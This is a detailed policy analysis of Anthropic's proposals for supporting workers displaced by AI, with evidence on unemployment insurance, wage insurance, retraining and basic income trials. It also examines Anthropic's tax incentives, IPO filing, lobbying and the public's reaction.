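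The main objection to universal support is its cost. If AI caused one in five job losses, paying everyone who lost a job would cost five times as much as paying only the people AI displaced. In the Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock*, the sociologist Monica Prasad describes how universal retraining plans under Nixon, Clinton and Obama all failed, largely over money. She writes that such programs seem unaffordable in a recession and unnecessary in a boom.

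An AI tax could help people who lose work without any test of why they lost their jobs, because Congress can tax AI companies and pay all unemployed people. However, a 3% tax on today's AI sales would cover little of the cost.

Anthropic mostly favors broad programs. Workers could get the main forms of support, beginning with unemployment insurance, without proving that AI caused their job loss. Anthropic would reserve some extra help, such as relocation money and longer income support, for workers in industries where AI is causing acute job losses.

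### Longer unemployment insurance

States usually pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks. The weekly payment is proportional to a person's former wages, up to a maximum, and averages about $500. At that average, a person could receive up to about $13,000, or $26,000 if the period were doubled to 52 weeks.

A federal program already extends unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment rate is high, but it can respond late, and Congress has repeatedly had to add emergency extensions. Anthropic would make the extension automatic and the same in every state.

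Economists worry that longer benefits make people less eager to find work. This is hard to test because states pay benefits for longer when jobs are already scarce, so longer benefits and high unemployment occur together even if the benefits don't cause the unemployment. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis tested it using errors in early unemployment estimates. States qualified for extensions based on these estimates, which statisticians later corrected, so some states paid benefits for longer than others only because their first estimate was too high.

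During the Great Recession, some states paid unemployment benefits for up to 99 weeks. Three economists compared states and found that the longer benefits had little effect on unemployment, raising the national rate by at most 0.3 percentage points at a time when it reached 10%.

Anthropic also cites research by Peter Ganong and colleagues on the pandemic, when the government added first $600 a week and later $300 to unemployment benefits. Bank records showed that recipients spent much more, while their rate of finding jobs fell far less than standard models predicted. This is weaker support for Anthropic's proposal because the research studied the effect of raising benefits rather than extending them.

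Both studies cover slumps, when jobs are scarce and one person searching less may only mean that someone else gets the job. If AI permanently reduced the number of jobs, discouraging job search would probably matter even less. But an extension could then last for years, and it would be hard to justify paying a former lawyer more than a former receptionist for that long. In its most severe scenario, Anthropic would gradually move everyone towards the same basic payment.

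The money could also arrive late. Many states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic, these systems took months to handle emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic wants these systems modernized before a crisis. That would not help graduates without a work history or most self-employed people, because they don't normally qualify for unemployment insurance.

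### Wage insurance

Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. The government paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Workers qualified only if their new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Anthropic also proposes a cap and a time limit, but doesn't say what they should be.

Suppose a worker's pay falls from $70,000 to $50,000 a year. Under the trade program's rules, she would receive half the difference, or $10,000 a year, and reach the $10,000 cap after one year.

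| | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old job | $70,000 | $70,000 | $140,000 |
| New job without wage insurance | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| New job with a $10,000 cap | $60,000 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| New job with no cap | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

The capped insurance replaces a quarter of the $40,000 she loses. If the new job paid $51,000, she would get no insurance and would end up $8,000 worse off over the two years than at $50,000.

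The best evidence for wage insurance comes from *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024). The paper follows 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compares those just below the eligibility age of 50 with those just above it. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could have distorted the comparison, so the paper subtracts the change at the same age among workers whose trade petitions the government had denied.

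In the first two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed than workers just too young to qualify. This advantage disappeared after four years, but by then the eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more than the other group's average of about $69,000. They returned to work about three months sooner, and their jobs weren't noticeably worse. A likely reason is that employers offer less to people who have been out of work longer, so returning sooner can make up for being willing to accept lower pay.

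Hyman and colleagues calculate that the program saved the government about $10,800 per eligible worker through lower unemployment payments and higher tax revenue. It probably cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, so by these estimates it paid for itself.

A Canadian trial in the mid-1990s had much weaker results. Researchers randomly offered half of 8,144 displaced workers a supplement worth 75% of their lost pay, up to C$250 a week (Voyer 2010, *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*). The offer raised the share who found full-time work within six months by 4.4 percentage points. But after 15 months, average earnings were 4.6% lower among workers offered the supplement than in the control group, and the government had spent a net C$1,340 per person offered it.

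In Germany, researchers sent brochures about wage insurance to randomly chosen eligible men. The brochures increased awareness and use of the program, but *Randomizing information on a targeted wage support program for older workers* reports no positive effects for unemployed men aged 50 to 54. The estimates are imprecise because so few men used the program.

Strict rules may explain part of the difference. Canadians had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and six in ten didn't find any job in time. Germans had to apply before they started their new job. The American program had neither rule, and more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. An earlier American version had the 26-week deadline, and few people received payments. But the deadline doesn't easily explain why the Canadian group later earned less than the control group.

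The American results also might not hold for a national program. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers didn't know who they were. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, an employer could offer $46,000 for a job that would otherwise pay $50,000, knowing that the government would cover half the difference. Part of the money would then go to employers.

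Wage insurance also depends on people finding a job. Voyer warns that the chances of success are slim where there are few jobs, even low-paid ones. Wage insurance would help the worker in the example if she found a job after a difficult search, but not if no one hired her.

### Retraining and help with job search

Retraining has a mixed record. Mathematica ran a large trial of services under the Workforce Investment Act, the main federal job training law from 1998 to 2014. In 28 local areas, it randomly assigned job seekers to three groups. The first could get only basic help, such as job listings. The second could also work one-to-one with an employment counselor, and the third could get funding for training as well.

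Counseling raised earnings, but adding access to training money did not raise them further within 30 months. That period may have been too short for training to raise earnings, and many people in the other groups found training elsewhere. Even so, the trial suggests that counseling alone, which cost less, was the better use of money.

A more recent Dutch trial supports this. *A randomized experiment on improving job search skills of older unemployed workers* (de Groot and van der Klaauw, 2026) evaluates a program that taught people to find work through their social networks. The experiment involved about 50,000 older unemployed people. Participation cost €470 per person and reduced benefit payments by about €715.

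Training works better when employers help design it. In WorkAdvance, an American program tested in a randomized trial, local organizations chose industries that were hiring, screened applicants, trained them for recognized qualifications and helped them find jobs. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of WorkAdvance and similar programs and found that earnings after training rose by just over a tenth to more than a third, mainly because participants moved into better-paid occupations.

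These programs served low-wage workers and selected applicants who seemed likely to succeed. They may do less for a 50-year-old accountant who already earned $80,000. They are also expensive and, as Equitable Growth points out, depend on strong demand for workers in some industry. If AI were replacing people in most industries, organizers would struggle to find one that would still need thousands of trainees when the course ended.

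Paying employers to train people avoids some of this guesswork. Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank, proposed a subsidy of $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position, which Anthropic included in its October 2025 paper. Prasad favors apprenticeships, in which people learn while an employer pays them. She argues in her article for the Niskanen Center that a firm can move an apprentice to new work when AI changes the old job, while a college can only guess which occupations will last. But an employer that expects to need fewer people has little reason to take on apprentices, even with a subsidy.

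### Payments after benefits run out

Anthropic proposes monthly payments, which it calls "basic needs relief", for people whose unemployment insurance has run out. The payments would also go to people entering the labor market who had searched for some time without success, such as graduates who don't qualify for unemployment insurance. People who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care and teaching, would get more. Anthropic doesn't suggest an amount.

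Using bank records, Peter Ganong and Pascal Noel found that household spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 12% when unemployment benefits ended, even though people knew in advance when that would happen. They calculated that, because spending drops so sharply, extending benefits protects living standards about four times as well as spending the same money on larger weekly payments.

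Jesse Rothstein and Robert Valletta studied people whose unemployment benefits ran out during and after two recessions. They found that food stamps and other aid replaced only a small part of the lost income, and that family poverty rose substantially.

The studies show that people need money at this point, but they don't test the payments Anthropic proposes. Those payments could make taking a job less worthwhile. Someone who receives $1,500 a month and loses all of it on taking a part-time job that pays $2,000 a month would be only $500 better off before tax. The government could reduce the payment gradually as the person earns more, but it would then have to support more people.

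The economist Edwards (2026) proposes combining long-term support with individual help. People would first have to search for work through a short-term program with counseling. Those who still had no job would meet an employment counselor and choose the most promising option, such as retraining or help moving to another area. She acknowledges that the United States has no clear historical example to follow. Her plan would need 5,000 trained counselors for a million long-term unemployed people if each could handle 200 people.

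### Basic income

A basic income would remove the need to check whether people are searching for work. It would also avoid the $1,500 problem above, because recipients keep the payment when they take a job. However, the taxes that fund it may discourage work.

One of the largest American trials gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. The nonprofit OpenResearch ran the trial, partly with money from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

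Eva Vivalt and colleagues found that people who received cash payments were 2 percentage points less likely to work than the control group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. They earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments, but their total income was roughly $9,900 a year higher. They spent much of the extra free time on leisure and didn't find better jobs. Their stress and access to food improved substantially at first, but these gains didn't last.

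Finland's trial is closer to the situation of displaced workers because everyone in it was unemployed at the start. The government paid 2,000 randomly chosen people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, about what they would have received in basic unemployment benefits. They could keep the money if they found work. In the year from November 2017, they worked about six days more than the control group. They also reported less mental strain and greater satisfaction with life. The rules for other unemployed people changed in 2018, which makes the small difference in work harder to interpret.

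The charity GiveDirectly has run a larger experiment in Kenya, where it made payments to all adults in 195 villages. In some villages people received about 75 cents a day for two years, in some they expect to receive it for twelve, and in others they got a lump sum. After about two years, people were not working less overall, though many had moved from paid jobs to running their own small businesses. Paying whole villages lets researchers see how the extra spending affects local businesses, which was not possible in the American trial.

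These trials provide little evidence about an economy with few jobs, because they mainly measure whether people choose to work less when work is available. If AI had eliminated most of the jobs people could do, a small fall in willingness to work would hardly matter, and might leave more openings for those who wanted them.

Most participants in the American trial had other income, so $1,000 a month was a large raise. It would replace only 15% of the pay of someone who lost an $80,000 job, and the trial doesn't show whether she could keep her home. A trial that pays a thousand people also can't show how paying every adult might change national rents, wages or taxes. And recipients who know that the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep working.

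The American results are more useful for judging a basic income introduced now, while most people can find jobs. They suggest that people would work slightly less and that the effect on their well-being might fade.

### Capital accounts

The 2025 tax law created capital accounts for children. The federal government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the money stays invested until the child turns 18. Anthropic would make such accounts permanent and extend them to young adults starting work and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Eventually every working-age adult would have one. People could withdraw money to retrain, move or earn a qualification.

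Anthropic doesn't say how the accounts would get the AI company shares it wants them to hold. Companies could donate the shares, the government could buy them, or Congress could collect them as a tax, as Sanders proposes for his public fund. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, a 1% stake in the company would be worth about $57 per person in the American labor force.

AI shares would offer some protection against displacement. If AI companies became very profitable by replacing workers, the workers' accounts would grow as their job prospects worsened. But if AI shares crashed and caused a recession, people could lose their jobs and much of their savings at the same time. A fund that owned shares in every industry would reduce that risk, though it would give people a smaller stake in AI.

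The larger problem is how long a deposit takes to grow. The table shows what a single $1,000 deposit would be worth in today's money, assuming a fixed annual return after inflation. A 6% return is roughly the long-run average for American shares, while 15% would be exceptional.

| Yearly return | After 5 years | After 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $1,338 | $2,854 |
| 15% | $2,011 | $12,375 |

If the account grew 6% a year, after five years it would hold enough to support someone at $20,000 a year for 24 days, and after 18 years for about seven weeks. For the account to hold $20,000 in five years, the deposit now would have to be about $14,900. The first children with federal accounts will turn 18 in 2043.

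Anthropic admits that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term and could not by themselves make up for permanent job loss that comes soon. To replace a meaningful part of anyone's wages, they would have to be much larger or start decades before people needed them. Letting people withdraw money for retraining would leave less for later.

### If the jobs do not come back

Anthropic warns that if AI permanently reduced the need for workers, some of these measures could make matters worse by "entrenching the link between income and employment". It expects to phase out some of its early measures if conditions move towards its most severe scenario.

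Wage insurance pays only people who find a job, so even a government that spent heavily on it would not help people no employer wanted. It could also encourage someone to move from a $70,000 job to one that pays $50,000. If AI took over the new job two years later, her next wage insurance claim would probably be based on the $50,000 salary. Tax credits for companies that keep their staff could similarly pay for jobs that will disappear anyway.

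Deciding when to end wage insurance would be hard, because a deep recession and the start of permanent job loss could look the same for a year or more. Ending it too soon would leave people without help in a labor market that might still recover, and people who had planned around the payments would object. This is an argument for making early programs temporary, with a fixed date on which Congress has to renew them or let them end.

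Money alone may also not be enough for people who permanently lose work. Anthropic shares Amodei's view that people need more than money, writing that "there is dignity in work", but it concentrates on money because that is the easier problem. According to Voyer, displaced workers in the Canadian trial said in group interviews that losing their job had hurt them personally as well as financially, and that getting back to work mattered to their identity and self-esteem.

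Those workers lost their jobs while most people around them were still employed, which may feel different from living in a society where few people work. Anthropic allows for this by suggesting that work may come to mean something different. For people who still want a job, it proposes spending part of the gains from AI on work with people and communities, in areas such as teaching and health care that already lack staff. It accepts that not everyone values work beyond the income it brings, but argues that filling these shortages would be worthwhile anyway.

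## Anthropic's interests and how the proposal was received

Anthropic would owe some of the taxes it lists as candidates, and its shareholders would owe others. The cost varies so much by design that the company has strong reasons to prefer some over others.

### What a tax would cost Anthropic

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second, according to Rijo. These figures count pay in shares as a cost, unlike the adjusted profit used earlier. A 3% tax on revenue would have nearly doubled the third-quarter loss, to $1.08 billion, if Anthropic had passed none of it on to customers.

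A tax on profits would have cost Anthropic much less than a tax on revenue. Over the two quarters combined, Anthropic made a profit of $407 million on revenue of $28.5 billion. A 21% tax on that profit would be $85 million, before any deduction for past losses, and a 3% tax on the revenue would be $855 million. The framework lists a levy on revenue as a candidate and leaves out a higher tax on profits, so Anthropic did not simply pick the taxes that would cost it least today. Its preference could change if it became very profitable, because at a 40% profit margin, a 3% revenue tax would take only 7.5% of its profit.

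Anthropic could afford a low rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, and a 3% levy would cost $2.4 billion a year at October's pace of sales. But Rijo also reports that Anthropic has committed to buying $895.4 billion of computing power, about 11 times its yearly sales at that pace. If sales fell short, even a low levy would be unwelcome.

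A capital gains tax would cost Anthropic nothing, but its founders, staff and investors would owe the tax if they sold shares after the offering.

The tax base would also affect how Anthropic fares against its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers. Korinek and Lockwood's consumer token tax exempts sales to businesses, so it would leave much of Anthropic's revenue untaxed and fall harder on ChatGPT, which has far more individual users. Korinek now works for Anthropic, but the exemption follows from the standard case against taxing production. Anthropic has not chosen between the designs, but if it endorsed a consumer tax, it would be supporting one of the versions that cost it least.

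### What Anthropic could gain

A mild tax can be worth paying if it makes a harsher one less likely. Sanders's bill would transfer half of Anthropic to the public, which would cost existing shareholders about $480 billion at the company's $965 billion valuation. If the 3% levy cost $2.4 billion every year forever, and investors discounted future costs at 10% a year, it would be equivalent to losing $24 billion today. Shareholders would benefit if accepting the levy reduced the chance of Sanders's bill becoming law by just over five percentage points.

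The levy would cost more than this if sales kept growing. Its expected cost would be lower if it began only in an unemployment crisis, as in Anthropic's framework, because the crisis may never come. Amodei used similar reasoning in January 2026, when he told billionaires to support a well-designed tax or risk getting a bad one designed by a mob.

Warren and Sanders had both made their plans public by the time the framework appeared, so it could have been partly a response to them. But the idea didn't come from their plans, because Amodei had suggested the 3% levy a year earlier. A 3% tax would have been $41 million on Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2025, and $509 million on its revenue for the same months of 2026. Amodei named a rate when it would have cost Anthropic little, and he and the company stopped specifying one as the potential bill grew. That looks bad, but the framework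 covers a much wider range of policies than one remark in an interview, and it is also vague about other things, such as the amount of the monthly payments.

Some critics suspect that Anthropic's warnings about jobs are a sales pitch. Bloomberg Tax's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes a long-standing accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing" by hyping its products as "so good that they're bad". An executive who hears that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs may well decide to buy AI products. Anthropic's offer to pay a future tax makes the warning more believable, and the company pays nothing until such a tax takes effect.

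This doesn't fit everything Anthropic does. Its own economists keep publishing findings that AI has had little effect on employment so far, which doesn't help sell AI as a replacement for workers. Frightening people can also hurt the company. In August 2026, Gizmodo cited a CNBC report that Anthropic would tell investors that public hostility to AI was a key risk to its business.

### The sale of shares

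Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft registration statement for an initial public offering. The framework and Amodei's essay followed nine days later. The week before the filing, the company had raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026).

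A company in this position wants politicians to see it as responsible and investors to see it as profitable. Offering to pay a tax with no set rate or date improves its standing with politicians and gives investors no cost to include in their forecasts. However, the timing is weak evidence of motive because Anthropic had already published tax ideas in October 2025.

The public version of the filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".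 A tax aimed at a handful of AI companies might count as disproportionate action, but the warning Stanciuc quotes concerns the reaction to Anthropic's views on safety, not the cost of supporting displaced workers.

The filing shows that Anthropic's leaders have unusual freedom to support a tax. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to weigh other interests besides those of shareholders, whom executives often argue they have to put first. After the offering, an entity owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board. If the founders endorsed a token tax, new investors could sell their shares but couldn't outvote the founders.

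Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, also expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely. He thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, partly to sound like a normal business. He notes that Anthropic wants the whole industry to act together and won't slow its own AI development alone. A tax law would normally meet that condition by applying across the industry.

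### Anthropic's conduct on tax bills

Osmonbekov reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had not responded when Fortune asked whether they supported the AI taxes and public ownership plans before Congress. The plans differ widely, and a company might reasonably like the idea of a tax but dislike all of them, so their silence doesn't mean they oppose a tax. Still, Anthropic had written three months earlier that it was "ready and willing" to pay, and the question gave it an easy chance to say which kind of tax it had in mind.

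Anthropic has been much more definite about safety. In October 2026, Politico reported that the company had taken a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override some state AI laws. A spokesperson confirmed that the bill contained the proposals in Anthropic's safety framework and said the company had been promoting them to lawmakers since June.

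A tax draft as precise as the safety draft would specify a rate, a base and a trigger, and it would be far better evidence of sincerity than a promise to pay a fair share. The safety draft also shows why a company might hesitate to be that specific, since details give opponents something to attack. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reports that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive, despite its reputation as the leading developer most concerned about safety.

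Anthropic spends heavily on politics to support laws it wants. It has given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC, or political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. It gave half of that in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). In one congressional primary in New York, groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. A group linked to OpenAI campaigned against him, and he lost. All this money went to support AI regulation, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic supports or opposes taxes.

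Earle quotes James Andrew Lewis, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, who argues that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". This is plausible for required safety testing, because small developers have less revenue to cover the cost, but less so for a tax like Casar's, which they wouldn't owe. A tax on revenue could still hurt companies that resell AI on thin margins, so Anthropic might gain a little from some tax designs.

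The money Anthropic has committed to the problem so far is voluntary. Its $350 million for research and fellowships equals about nine weeks of a 3% tax on its third-quarter revenue. Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay that he and his co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they keep that pledge, the total could exceed many years of a 3% tax. But the founders will decide who gets the money, whereas a tax would let Congress give displaced workers a legal right to support.

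### Amodei's changing statements on job loss

In May 2025, Amodei gave a number, a date and a tax rate. By June 2026, he gave none of these.

| When | What he said about jobs | What he suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Before leaving OpenAI in 2020 | AI could leave people jobless and cause political strife | Immersive video games |
| May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years | A levy of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue |
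| January 2026 | Repeated the forecast for entry-level jobs | Progressive taxes, either general or aimed at AI companies |
| June 2026 | Large and enduring job loss is "a decent possibility" | Basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains |

The 2025 forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so there is no sign yet of the rise Amodei described, but the forecast has more than three years left. The June version is almost impossible to prove wrong because it describes only a possibility and gives no date. Amodei may have become more cautious because Anthropic's own economists had found so little displacement, or because a chief executive who is about to sell shares has to be careful about what he predicts. He has not withdrawn the earlier figures.

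In the June essay he also denied trying to be a "prophet of doom", as Huamani reports, and wrote that he wanted policymakers and companies to have the best chance to adapt. According to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he said in December 2026 that risks to employment could affect how quickly AI systems are introduced in the United States, but he opposed a pause by the American industry alone. Slower introduction would reduce Anthropic's sales, so this statement goes against the company's interests more than saying that taxes may someday be necessary.

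In November 2026, several websites reported that Amodei had once wanted to use video games to pacify people who lost their jobs. The story comes from a Wall Street Journal profile of Amodei and his sister Daniela. *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the idea in debates with colleagues at OpenAI, and that it is uncertain whether he still believes it. *Anthropic's Amodei Once Suggested Immersive Video Games Could Calm AI Job-Loss Unrest* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Amodei made the remarks on Slack, a workplace chat service, and that the Journal neither describes them as an official proposal nor explains how the games were supposed to work.

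Old chat messages are a poor guide to what Amodei would do now, but they weaken the accusation of doom marketing because they show he was worried about AI and unemployment before Anthropic existed.

### OpenAI, Trump and Gates

OpenAI published its own proposals in April 2026, two months before Anthropic, in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper suggested shifting taxation from wages towards capital, for example through higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest investors. It also proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns to citizens. Anthropic mentions public investment funds only as a possible measure in its most severe scenario. Both companies think a tax system built on wages will struggle if AI takes over much of the work, and neither proposed a tax rate.

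Later, in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed public ownership with Sanders. Osmonbekov reports that the two agreed the public should have a stake in AI companies. That leaves open how large the stake should be and whether the public's shares should carry votes, as Sanders wants. In a company worth $1 trillion, the difference between a 1% stake and a 50% stake is $490 billion.

On the day Anthropic published its framework, Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public. Huamani quotes him predicting that if this happened, "the public will become very rich". At its June valuation, Anthropic is worth about $2,800 per American, so giving away a few percent of its shares would make nobody rich. Under a voluntary scheme, the company that gives least also has an advantage because it keeps more money to compete with, and a tax avoids this problem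 by making every company pay.

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wants to tax both AI tokens and robots. In a 2017 interview, he argued that if a robot took over a factory worker's $50,000 job, the government should tax the robot at a similar level to the worker. Osmonbekov reports that Gates has now extended the idea to tokens because he thinks the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" and that many jobs "will disappear forever". Taken literally, this would require very high tax rates, since in the earlier example of an $80,000 worker and a $20,000 AI service, replacing the payroll tax alone would take a 61% tax on the service.

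Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has been more specific than Anthropic or OpenAI. He said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its AI token usage. Such a tax would be much easier for DuckDuckGo to bear than for Anthropic, because AI is only one feature of DuckDuckGo's product.

### Critics on the left and right, and among economists

On the left, Casar accuses supporters of a basic income of tolerating mass unemployment. That is only partly fair to Amodei, who would try to slow job losses first. It is a stronger criticism of Anthropic's plan to wait for record unemployment before taxing AI use.

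David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the idea from the right. In June 2025, he said that a future in which people live on government benefits instead of working was a fantasy of the left and would not happen. That October, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring politicians into writing rules that suited it. Anthropic's best answer to the first point is that its most expensive policies are conditional, so the new taxes would never start if Sacks is right about jobs. This doesn't apply to the training grants and tax credits that Anthropic recommends at about 5% unemployment, which would cost money even if AI displaced hardly anyone.

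The economist Patel complains that lawmakers are comparing AI taxes before deciding what the taxes are for. That criticism applies less to Anthropic, which wants to replace lost tax revenue. But a levy on AI use is an odd choice for this when broader taxes are available. Anthropic can reply that it has listed the levy only as an option.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, an economist at Tufts University, makes the broader complaint that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. He writes that investors got the prospectus after the railway manias, and that AI now needs a second one. In Anthropic's defense, a prospectus exists to inform people who may buy the shares, and the company publishes research on AI and jobs elsewhere. But that research is voluntary, and Anthropic decides what to include. If the company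 had to publish an estimate of how many jobs its customers were automating, Congress would have much of the information it needs to design a tax.

### What the public thinks

In the autumn of 2017, Gallup and Northeastern University surveyed 3,297 American adults by mail and found that 48% supported a universal basic income as a way to help Americans who lose their jobs because of AI. Of those supporters, 80% thought companies that benefit from AI should pay higher taxes to fund it, but fewer than half were willing to pay higher taxes themselves.

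The supporters who wanted to tax companies made up about 38% of the whole sample. Total support for such a tax may have been higher, because someone can oppose a basic income and still want AI companies to pay for retraining. It might have been lower if respondents had been told that companies can pass a tax on to their customers.

Support also seems to depend on the scenario in the question. In the same year, the Pew Research Center asked 4,135 adults to imagine that robots and computers could do most of the jobs people do today. In that case, 60% favored a guaranteed income for everyone, and 58% wanted limits on how many jobs businesses could hand over to machines. Support for a guaranteed income was 12 points higher than in the Gallup survey, perhaps because Pew described a world in which most work had already gone to machines. Both surveys took place five years before the release of ChatGPT,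 when few people had used AI at work or had reason to fear that it would replace them.
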